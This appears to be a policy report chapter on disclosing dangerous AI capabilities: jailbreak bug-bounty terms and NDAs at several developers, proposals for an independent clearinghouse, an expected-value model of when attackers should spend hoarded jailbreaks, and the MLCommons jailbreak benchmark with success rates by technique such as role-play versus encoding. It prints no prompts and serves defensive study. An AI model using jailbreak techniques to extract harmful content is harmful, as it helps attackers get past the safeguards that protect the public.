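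An agreement among members leaves out other developers, including some whose models anyone can download. Under such an agreement, the companies best placed to imitate a success also learn of it. A warning that describes the kind of danger and how to test for it would help a competitor check its own model, without having to explain how the first company's model acquired the skill. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that Congress or the Federal Trade Commission could protect safety-related exchanges from antitrust lawsuits if an independent body carried information between companies.

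### A warning without a finding

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

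A weakness in an encryption method is more like a capability than an ordinary bug, because the method may be part of thousands of products and no vendor can repair them all. The agencies published advice but did not reveal which methods the discoveries affected, how well any attack worked or what it cost. In its guidance, the NSA listed several methods to remove from government systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not claim that anyone had broken them.

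Anthropic had handled a different finding more openly a few days earlier. It published theoretical research on attacking lattice cryptography, which some of the new quantum-resistant standards use. Before publication, it showed the work to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice.

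Many readers connected the two announcements. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, quotes a US official who said that the NSA's warning concerned another discovery but would not name the companies. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

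The secrecy may have been justified, because naming the weakened method would have shown attackers where to concentrate, and replacing encryption takes years. But businesses could not tell whether their own systems were at risk or whether the discovery justified an emergency budget, and cryptographers could not check whether the agencies had judged it correctly. The companies could have published hashes of their reports, as Anthropic did with its Mythos findings. Without revealing anything about the method, the government could also have said whether independent cryptographers had reviewed the work.

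### Which firms get early access

Early warnings also give the firms that receive them a commercial advantage. In 2014 a few companies heard in advance about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and then advertised that they were already safe, while distributors of the Linux operating system were unprepared. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the episode in an account of two embargoes that broke in October 2026, one because someone posted Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Security teams label such information to show who may see it, from "named recipients only" to "anyone", but the labels have no legal force.

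Early access to a model can give a firm a larger advantage, because the firm can search all its own software for flaws instead of fixing just one. In an essay for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, four Comcast employees argue that developers should not decide alone who gets early access. No single company knows what equipment every industry uses, so it may overlook whole sectors. Firms left out may also suspect favouritism. The essay proposes five questions that any scheme should answer publicly, and the June order answers them only in part.

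| Question | Aspen Digital's answer | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose failure would cause serious public harm, or whose technology could yield important findings | "Trusted partners", with no criteria |
| What must they do? | Handle the model securely, test it methodically and share lessons promptly | Does not specify partners' duties |
| Who gets access when? | Groups join in phases, so repairs can begin before access widens | The government may go first, by up to 30 days |
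| Who coordinates? | Existing public-private bodies | Several agencies, including the NSA and CISA |
| Who sets the rules? | Published terms, with penalties for misuse | Agencies design a voluntary framework with developers |

The authors' employer runs a large communications network, so it would probably qualify under their first criterion. Publishing the criteria would still help its competitors, who could see why the developer had excluded them and apply. Early recipients would keep an advantage, but a rule requiring them to promptly share what they learned would shorten it.

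### A government that also attacks

Someone who reports a finding to a government cannot be sure the government will use it only for defence. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse and decides which models qualify for early access, but it also exploits software flaws for espionage. The June order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which deals with individual flaws and would be hard to apply to a model that can find thousands of them. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves the agencies to decide what those rules will be.

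A developer can reduce the risk that a government agency will delay a repair by keeping a software flaw to itself. It could report each flaw directly to the software's maker and tell the government only what the model can do, how often it succeeds and at what cost. This would not help with flaws that the agency found during its own 30 days with the model.

Foreign defenders have less influence over this. The summary of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* limits the plan to US companies, law and government, and leaves other countries to later work. The paper suggests that the US government could warn allies, but whether a hospital in Brazil heard in time would depend on American officials. Small American organisations fare somewhat better, at least in stated policy. The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools,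 including covered models where appropriate. Many of them would probably benefit more from a finished patch than from a model that found 300 flaws they had no staff to fix.

### Biology

There are fewer channels for reporting biological capabilities, since the clearinghouse handles software flaws and the test for covered models measures only cyber skills. Anthropic's promise of early access covers any capability relevant to national security, but it is one company's voluntary commitment.

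In O'Brien and colleagues' second hypothetical case, someone makes an open-source biological design tool meaningfully better at designing pathogens. No company can withdraw the tool, because people already have copies. The government can only follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures, such as better DNA screening. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, so defenders need more warning.

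Checking the report is also harder. CISA could run a model against a simulated network, but confirming that a designed pathogen works could mean making it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an evaluator can break the law by verifying a finding, for example by producing a controlled substance a model designed. The coordinator might therefore have to act on computer predictions alone, as the DNA suppliers did with Microsoft's redesigned toxins. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is setting up a permanent working group to deal with weaknesses in screening software, but someone who found that a chatbot could guide a novice through growing a virus would need to report it elsewhere.

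## How outside researchers report jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets several companies' chatbots to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The wording works on almost any forbidden question, which makes it a universal jailbreak, and she wants the companies to fix it. She could report a browser bug under well-known rules and publish it a few months later, but the rules for jailbreaks depend on the company and the kind of harm.

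Software companies have long run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic began testing an invitation-only programme that August. The next July, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers (OpenAI, 2025).

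Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI-safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they argue that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that most of the others impose sweeping non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and grade the reports themselves. Both men regularly look for jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better terms but also know the existing ones at first hand.

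### Routes at five developers

The table compares the routes open to the researcher in the second half of 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are the source for the Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) entries and for the disclosure terms of Anthropic's cyber programme.

| Route | What it accepts | Who may submit | What the finder may tell others | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set of biosafety questions | Applicants OpenAI selects | Nothing about the finding without consent | OpenAI |
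| Anthropic, biological | Universal jailbreaks that produce detailed, harmful biology | Applicants Anthropic selects | Nothing about the finding without consent | Anthropic, with an unpublished rubric |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Other affected developers, and the public on an agreed date | Anthropic |
| Google | Complaints about single answers, through the product | Any user | No agreement reported | Google, without telling the finder |
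| Meta | No jailbreaks | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Model problems, by email | Anyone | No agreement reported | No known process |

A researcher who finds a jailbreak in an OpenAI model might first try the public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March. It rewards people who show, for example, that text planted by an attacker can hijack another user's AI agent, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A universal jailbreak often doesn't qualify because it has no such steps, even though it easily meets the requirement of direct harm.

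Researchers can also report jailbreaks through OpenAI's private Bio Bounty, which OpenAI made permanent in July, doubling the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants send their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI selects them. Under the terms for the previous model, set out in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), a single prompt had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. For conventional software flaws, OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

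Anthropic's biological programme is similar. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives participants free use of a model with the latest safeguards. Anthropic judges each jailbreak by how well it gets the model to answer a set of harmful questions, which it shows only to accepted participants. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a jailbreak qualifies until they have joined and signed the NDA.

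Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies mention only biology in their own terms, so researchers would have to report a jailbreak that worked only for chemical weapons another way.

The two authors also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to take such a jailbreak. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites anyone to email the company a jailbreak with enough detail to reproduce it. But the policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's computer systems and excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak gets what the policy promises other researchers, including a reply within three business days and no legal action over research done in good faith. Until May 2026, Anthropic also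 ran an older programme on the bounty platform HackerOne that gave a different address for jailbreaks.

Google's users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to track the complaint. With either option, a researcher can only report answers one at a time and can't describe the jailbreak method, which Google would need to know to block it.

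SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs people to report model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one report to one company, and SpaceXAI may have acted on it without telling him. Still, a researcher who hears nothing back can't know whether it is safe to publish.

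Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's own record of a danger could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, so developers have a reason not to acknowledge reports. There is no direct evidence that SpaceXAI reasoned this way. Withholding acknowledgment would also be risky, because even an automated reply to a detailed warning is a record that the warning arrived.

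### A closed programme and an open one

Anthropic set up its cyber programme after the US government took Fable 5 offline. Anyone can submit a Fable 5 jailbreak to the programme without signing an NDA, but Anthropic does not pay for submissions. The finder may tell other affected developers, and may publish once she and Anthropic agree on the timing. If the researcher's technique also got Fable 5 to write ransomware, she could report that result to this programme on much better terms than those for reporting the virus instructions.

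She would also have a clearer idea of what counted than in the biological programme, where both the questions and the grading rubric are secret. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block, including ransomware, malware development and tampering with logs to hide an intrusion. A second group includes penetration testing and exploit development, which are ordinary work for security professionals. Anthropic blocks these requests too until it can better identify legitimate users. Tricks that reveal Claude's standing instructions don't count, because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself. The company has also published its draft severity scale.

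Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, and the timing supports them. After the export order, Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well, and nothing comparable had happened in biology.

There are also better reasons for treating biology differently. Defences against a new virus take far longer to develop than a software patch. An attacker learns little from a list of forbidden cyber activities, but a novice could learn which steps matter from a set of precise questions about making a pathogen. These reasons justify keeping the questions and the model's answers secret, but they don't explain why the researcher isn't allowed to say, a year after a successful repair, that she found a universal jailbreak.

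### Reasons for confidentiality, and the replies

Developers' best argument for an NDA is that anyone can use a working jailbreak until the developer responds, so a participant who publishes early could do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. A developer also has some reason to keep a jailbreak secret after fixing the model, because a reworded version may get past the fix, or the original may still work on another company's model.

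The last possibility is also an argument against the NDA. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may not disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, "even resolved ones". Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether a participant may warn a second developer, but the wording seems to plainly prohibit it. But in its general policy, Anthropic asks people who find a technical flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. A researcher who joins the bounty to report a biological jailbreak gives up that freedom.

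The NDA also has no fixed end date, unlike the 30- and 45-day waits that Anthropic has set for flaws in other people's software. If a maintainer asked Anthropic for permanent silence, Anthropic would probably argue for coordinated disclosure instead. The comparison is imperfect because a software patch can remove a bug completely, but that difference would justify a longer embargo more easily than a permanent one.

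Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what was wrong with it, especially when it might not pay. Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme, adding that a participant had no recourse if OpenAI rejected her submission. One wrote that the subject interested them but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments cannot show how many capable people stay away, but they do suggest that such terms put some off. Developers may not notice, because people who never apply leave no record.

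Confidentiality also determines who can publish how well jailbreaks worked and how much effort they took. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest in which 339 people tried to get past eight levels of safeguards. They had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams passed every level and earned a total of $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

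These figures show customers that the safeguards were hard but not impossible to beat. They reveal no prompts, though they give attackers a rough idea of how much work to expect. But participants in a closed programme cannot publish such figures without permission, so the public sees them only when the developer agrees. A developer that publicises its success in outside tests has a reason to delay reporting a test it failed.

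The same interest affects how developers grade the severity of a jailbreak. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide on their own when to make repairs, and do not guarantee that they will act. The researcher has fewer contacts than Gleave and would be in a weaker position. The label "borderline-universal" shows how much people can disagree about a grade even when everyone acts in good faith.

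### Where the software rules fit badly

Coordinated disclosure usually begins with the maker of the faulty product. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, no single company can decide when publication is safe. If one developer fixes its model in a week and another takes three months, publishing after the first fix exposes the second company's users. CERT/CC has long dealt with the same problem in software, where many products can share a faulty component. Software makers can usually identify the shared code, but an AI developer may have to test its own model to find out whether the jailbreak works on it, which it can't do if an NDA prevents it from seeing the prompt.

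Such overlap may be common, because many jailbreaks use general tricks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The other two models were evidently more resistant, so a technique that is dangerous when used on one company's model may be harmless when used on another's.

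Fixes are also hard to confirm. If a developer changes its classifier, tries the researcher's prompt 20 times and gets 20 refusals, the prompt's true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). The developer would need about 300 refusals in a row to bring that limit down to 1 per cent, and the result would apply only to that wording. An embargo that ends "after a fix" therefore needs an agreed test of what counts as a fix.

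Chance also affects whether a jailbreak qualifies for a reward. Suppose a researcher's prompt gets a full answer to any given question 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In a single run, it would get full answers to all five of OpenAI's 2026 questions 33 per cent of the time, and to all ten of the 2025 questions only 11 per cent of the time. An attacker could repeat the failed questions, so a jailbreak that usually fails a one-run test can still be very reliable for someone patient.

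OpenAI's public programme accepts text that hijacks AI agents only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time. This threshold helps staff reproduce reports without spending days on each one. But it is a poor measure of harm, because an attack with a 30 per cent success rate would fall short of it and still hijack about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read a web page. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, and the exact version of the model.

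Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on feedback through the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which gives their claim some support, but the classifier covered one technique and blocked more harmless requests.

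Google may be right that lasting repairs are slow. That would be a good reason not to promise one within 90 days, but not a reason to make detailed reports difficult. If a repair will take a year, Google has more reason to want the report early, and it could meanwhile watch for people using the technique.

### Proposals for an independent channel

In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* bringing three practices from software security to general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators would file standard flaw reports, developers would run disclosure programmes that could coordinate reports of flaws affecting many systems, and developers would offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish evaluators acting in good faith. The safe harbour matters to researchers who find jailbreaks because confirming that a jailbreak works breaks most developers'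 usage rules.

Longpre and colleagues also began designing a report form that finders could complete quickly and developers could use to reproduce the flaw. They say the form is hard to design because the relevant information depends, for example, on whether the flaw has already hurt someone. A form could require finders to state the number of attempts, which would help developers account for chance, but it would not ensure that developers read the report.

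Barton-Cooper and Gleave begin with changes that each developer could make now. NDAs could cover harmful answers and full prompts, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak was fixed or a fixed period had passed. Finders could always notify governments and other affected developers. Developers would accept reports of both cyber and weapons jailbreaks all year, and would publish a grading rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply. If a finder disputed a grade, an independent expert would assess the jailbreak. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would include the overruling in published statistics.

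In the longer term, the two authors want an independent clearinghouse. The researcher would prove her identity and submit her jailbreak once. Specialists would grade it on a common scale, and the clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. The developers would split the bounty. After the embargo, the researcher could publish with credit, and the clearinghouse would report how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

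If those statistics showed that one company took five days to repair a typical jailbreak and another took sixty, customers and regulators would know which company to press, but an attacker with a new jailbreak would also know which model to use it on. Publishing the figures is probably still right, because a slow developer has little reason to speed up while nobody can see the delay. A clearinghouse could reduce the danger by publishing quarterly averages only after the repairs were complete.

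The jailbreak clearinghouse's store of prompts is a bigger worry, because it would attract spies. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues describe could keep little on file, but a clearinghouse would need the working prompts, including ones that some developers had not yet blocked. Notifying governments and developers at the same time also has a drawback after the Fable 5 order, because a developer would have no time to assess a report before officials began asking about it.

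Parts of a system for reporting jailbreaks already exist. 0DIN runs an independent bounty programme that covers them, and in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* it claims to have collected eleven that worked on Fable 5 before the model went offline. Because it runs a bounty, 0DIN has an interest in a high count, and the count does not show whether any of the eleven was serious. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement lets member companies warn each other, but outside researchers cannot use it themselves.

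FLARE-AI is closer to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released this open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so a researcher could reach several developers through one trusted institution. The project is at an early stage and cannot make developers respond. A researcher might also hesitate to use it because CISA uses CERT/CC's platform, and she may not know whether officials will see a report about a model the government could restrict.

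British agencies have been more cautious in supporting programmes that invite outsiders to report jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports a joint post by staff of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI, written after OpenAI and Anthropic had launched new bounties. "Public disclosure" in the headline refers to these programmes, and the agencies left open how public they should be. The agencies hoped the programmes would keep safeguards up to date after a model's release and encourage researchers to report what they found.

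The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. They said a developer should have sound basic security and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before inviting reports of more. They wanted programmes to have a clear scope and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They added that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Their questions for further research included how to handle an attack that transfers between models and how to judge severity without knowing where someone will deploy the model. Anthropic's experience with software maintainers offers some support for the warning about workload. A jailbreak channel open to everyone could likewise receive thousands of reports of minor problems, such as prompts that produce rude jokes.

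### Why attackers may also stay silent

Honest finders often stay silent because of an NDA or because nobody replies to them, while malicious finders may stay silent because they expect their jailbreak to be worth more later. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this second choice. An attacker who uses a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to notice and block. If he waits, he may get to use it on a more capable model, but in the meantime someone else may find it or a new safeguard may stop it working.

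The model has two parameters. The half-life *h* is the time in which the chance that a jailbreak still works falls by half, so after a wait of *t* months that chance is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The doubling time *τ* is how long models take to double in capability. Each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so after *t* months a working jailbreak is worth 1 + *t*/*τ* times its present value. The expected value of waiting is the product:

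*U*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or about 1.44*h* − *τ*. If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, so waiting is better whenever the half-life is longer than about three months. The table assumes a jailbreak that would earn $100 if used today.

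| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | $100 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | $122 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | $190 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | $778 |

The last row shows what would happen if jailbreaks lasted five years, roughly the median survival time that an earlier study estimated for secret software exploits. Jailbreaks probably stop working sooner, because developers retrain and replace their models far more often than most software makers rewrite their code.

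If attackers behave like this, public jailbreaks are a biased sample, and the strongest may be missing. The thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak are still good evidence, since those testers had no reason to withhold one. A lack of attacks by criminals is weaker evidence, because some may be waiting. The essay also suggests that some capable groups have not started looking for jailbreaks because current models are not yet useful enough to them.

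The result depends heavily on how a jailbreak's value grows with capability. If the value doubled each time capability doubled, instead of rising by a fixed amount, an attacker with a half-life above 4.3 months would gain by waiting forever, which is an absurd prediction. If the value levelled off, because a criminal can launder only so much money, the attacker would wait less than the table suggests. The essay acknowledges both possibilities.

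The model also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak once. Someone who can use it quietly on a few targets without alerting the developer does not have to choose between using it now and saving it for later. The jailbreak's chance of survival also does not fall smoothly in practice. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If new AI models often come with new safeguards, a jailbreak is most likely to fail at the release the attacker is waiting for. But some new models still fall to very common jailbreaks, as the essay notes.

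The essay gives no direct evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks, only the judgement that some well-funded groups probably are. There is a precedent, since governments certainly hoard software flaws.

Better reporting would shorten the half-life, because more people would look for jailbreaks and developers would hear about them sooner. If it cut the half-life from twelve months to six, the attacker's expected profit would fall from $190 to $122. He would also attack almost nine months earlier, with a weaker model but against defenders who had less time to prepare. With a half-life of two months, he would have no reason to wait. A developer that improves its reporting channel might therefore see more attacks at first, and could wrongly conclude that the channel had made things worse.

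Applying the model in practice requires knowing the half-life, but the essay gives no measured value for jailbreaks. Developers could estimate it from their bounty records, which should show when each jailbreak was first reported, whether someone else reported it later, and when it stopped working. They could publish those dates without releasing the prompts.

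## How much a public jailbreak benchmark reveals

A developer's bounty records cover only its own models. Comparing several companies' models means trying the same jailbreaks on all of them and then deciding how much of the comparison to publish. MLCommons, an organisation in which companies, academics and civil-society groups develop tests for AI, made that decision in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall result for each of eight named models tested with jailbreaks on eleven kinds of harm, but not each model's result for each harm.

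### What the benchmark measures

The researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of the eleven hazards, which range from violent crime to defamation. They sent each request to the models in plain form, and again after rewriting it with known jailbreaks, such as role-play or an unusual encoding. Each attempt was a single text message. They used twelve jailbreaks from eight categories, but their automated evaluator could not handle one category, so the results cover eleven jailbreaks from seven categories.

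The evaluator is a set of language models that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer count as unsafe, so an answer can be unsafe by this standard without containing usable instructions.

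The *Resilience Gap* is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers to the jailbreak versions. Across all models and hazards it was 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points. Results for six of the eleven hazards show how much the gap varied:

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
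| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models gave the fewest unsafe answers to plain requests about violence and weapons, but jailbreaks removed most of that advantage. Jailbreaks slightly reduced unsafe answers about sexual content, yet more than one answer in six was still unsafe, so a small gap between plain and jailbroken requests does not mean that a model is safe.

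The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero. Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the evaluator may have misread their answers.

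Role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for jailbreaks that ask for an answer in a structured format. Encoding tricks and several other categories succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers picked requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered unsafely, and tuned the jailbreaks to succeed as often as possible.

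### The reporting rule

For each named model, MLCommons publishes the Resilience Gap and two overall grades, one for plain requests and one for jailbreaks. Each grade depends on how the model's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference model. If the reference rate were 10 per cent, a model at 5 per cent or below would be "Very Good" and one at 30 per cent or above would be "Poor". "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1 per cent or less, regardless of the reference rate.

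MLCommons publishes results by hazard and by jailbreak category only as averages across all eight models. It withholds the jailbreaks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the evaluator's exact configuration, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the code for the jailbreaks.

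MLCommons was more secretive a year earlier. It found that none of the 39 models in version 0.5 kept its safety rating under attack, but its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* removed the models' names from the results. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, its ordinary safety benchmark, which uses no jailbreaks, gives every model a public grade for each hazard. MLCommons withholds a similar breakdown for jailbreaks.

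### What the withheld cells would show

Suppose a benchmark tests three models on three hazards. The numbers are invented rates of unsafe answers under attack.

| Model | Weapons | Fraud | Hate | Overall (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 28% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 18% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Pooled (published) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under the MLCommons rule, readers would see only the last column and the bottom row, where every figure is 20 per cent. An attacker who wanted help with a weapon would have no reason to prefer one model over another. With the full table, the attacker would choose model B, where getting an unsafe answer would take 2.5 attempts on average, compared with 50 on model A.

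A school choosing a chatbot might care most about hate speech. Model B would be the school's best choice, but the published figures make the three models look identical. A regulator responsible for weapons would learn that the average model fails one time in five, but not that the regulator should start with model B's developer.

The real results are less uniform, so they reveal more. An attacker can see which models have the largest gaps and that role-play is a better first attempt than an encoding trick. Pooled figures can also reveal individual cells when the counts are small. For example, the 1.56 per cent for plain requests about violent crime is three unsafe answers out of 192, so at least five of the eight models gave none.

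### Why MLCommons withheld them

Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues judged each disclosure by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether they mainly lack information or materials. A list of easily jailbroken models helps an attacker who lacks information, but not one who knows how to make a weapon and can't get the ingredients.

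The weapons category did worst on this test, because the harm could be catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops people from causing it. MLCommons expects to keep pooling its weapons results in later versions. Child sexual exploitation received equally close scrutiny because its content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future.

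MLCommons withheld every hazard's breakdown in version 1.0 because it could not provide useful margins of error. It had agreed to a member organisation's proposal to publish such sensitive results only with those margins. Each model received only 24 plain requests per hazard, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary safety benchmark's official test. If a model answered all 24 safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 12 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

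The evaluator added a larger error. When the researchers checked it against answers that people had labelled, it classified 37.9 per cent of the safe answers as unsafe and 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe. Readers can't use these rates to correct the published results, because at these rates the evaluator would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of answers across the benchmark as unsafe, and it flagged only 18.65 per cent of the answers to jailbreaks. The labelled answers were presumably harder to classify than most.

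The same evaluator produced the overall results that MLCommons did publish. Maple and colleagues argue that grading every model against a common reference offsets some of the error, though they acknowledge that the error may differ between models. Each overall result also draws on eleven times as many requests as the result for a single hazard. The overall results are therefore more reliable than the withheld cells, but a buyer shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a few points.

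### Reviewers and providers

MLCommons showed its preliminary results and the proposed rule to members of its working group and outside experts before publication. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed its approach to that topic, and participants in an international standards group on AI testing also advised it. MLCommons plans to reconsider the rule for version 1.1 and regards publication as one way to get feedback.

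The model providers received 14 days' notice. Because all eight models have open weights, a provider could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. When MLCommons announced its general benchmarking policy, it said it wanted to balance notice to developers against timely testing of as many models as possible. Letting providers refuse any unfavourable result would have defeated the aim of timely, broad testing, as would the exit clause for embedded assessments.

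The policy also governs whether MLCommons names a model whose results it withholds. Maple and colleagues do not say whether it would, and the question did not arise in this version. It will matter more when MLCommons tests closed models, because MLCommons notes that their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. If it left out such models without naming them, readers could not tell whether a provider had refused or its model was never selected. They could partly check by repeating the selection, which ranks models by monthly Hugging Face downloads. But two of the ten selected models dropped out of version 1.0 because a hosting company changed its catalogue, so a missing name would not prove a refusal.

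### Does pooling shield weak vendors?

Publishing only overall figures for each model protects a vendor whose model is weak in one area. A model that gave unsafe answers to 60 per cent of weapons jailbreaks and 10 per cent of the rest would average 14.5 per cent, better than the benchmark's overall 18.65 per cent. Customers would not see the weakness, and the developer would face little public pressure to fix it. A vendor whose model is weak in every area is not protected, because the model's name appears beside its overall gap.

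The companies that might benefit from pooling also help run the benchmark. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight models are Google's. MLCommons answers concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to its open process and its directors' legal duties to the organisation. Nothing suggests that Google influenced the reporting rule. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the rule if an auditor with no stake in the models confirmed that none of the withheld cells showed an extreme weakness.

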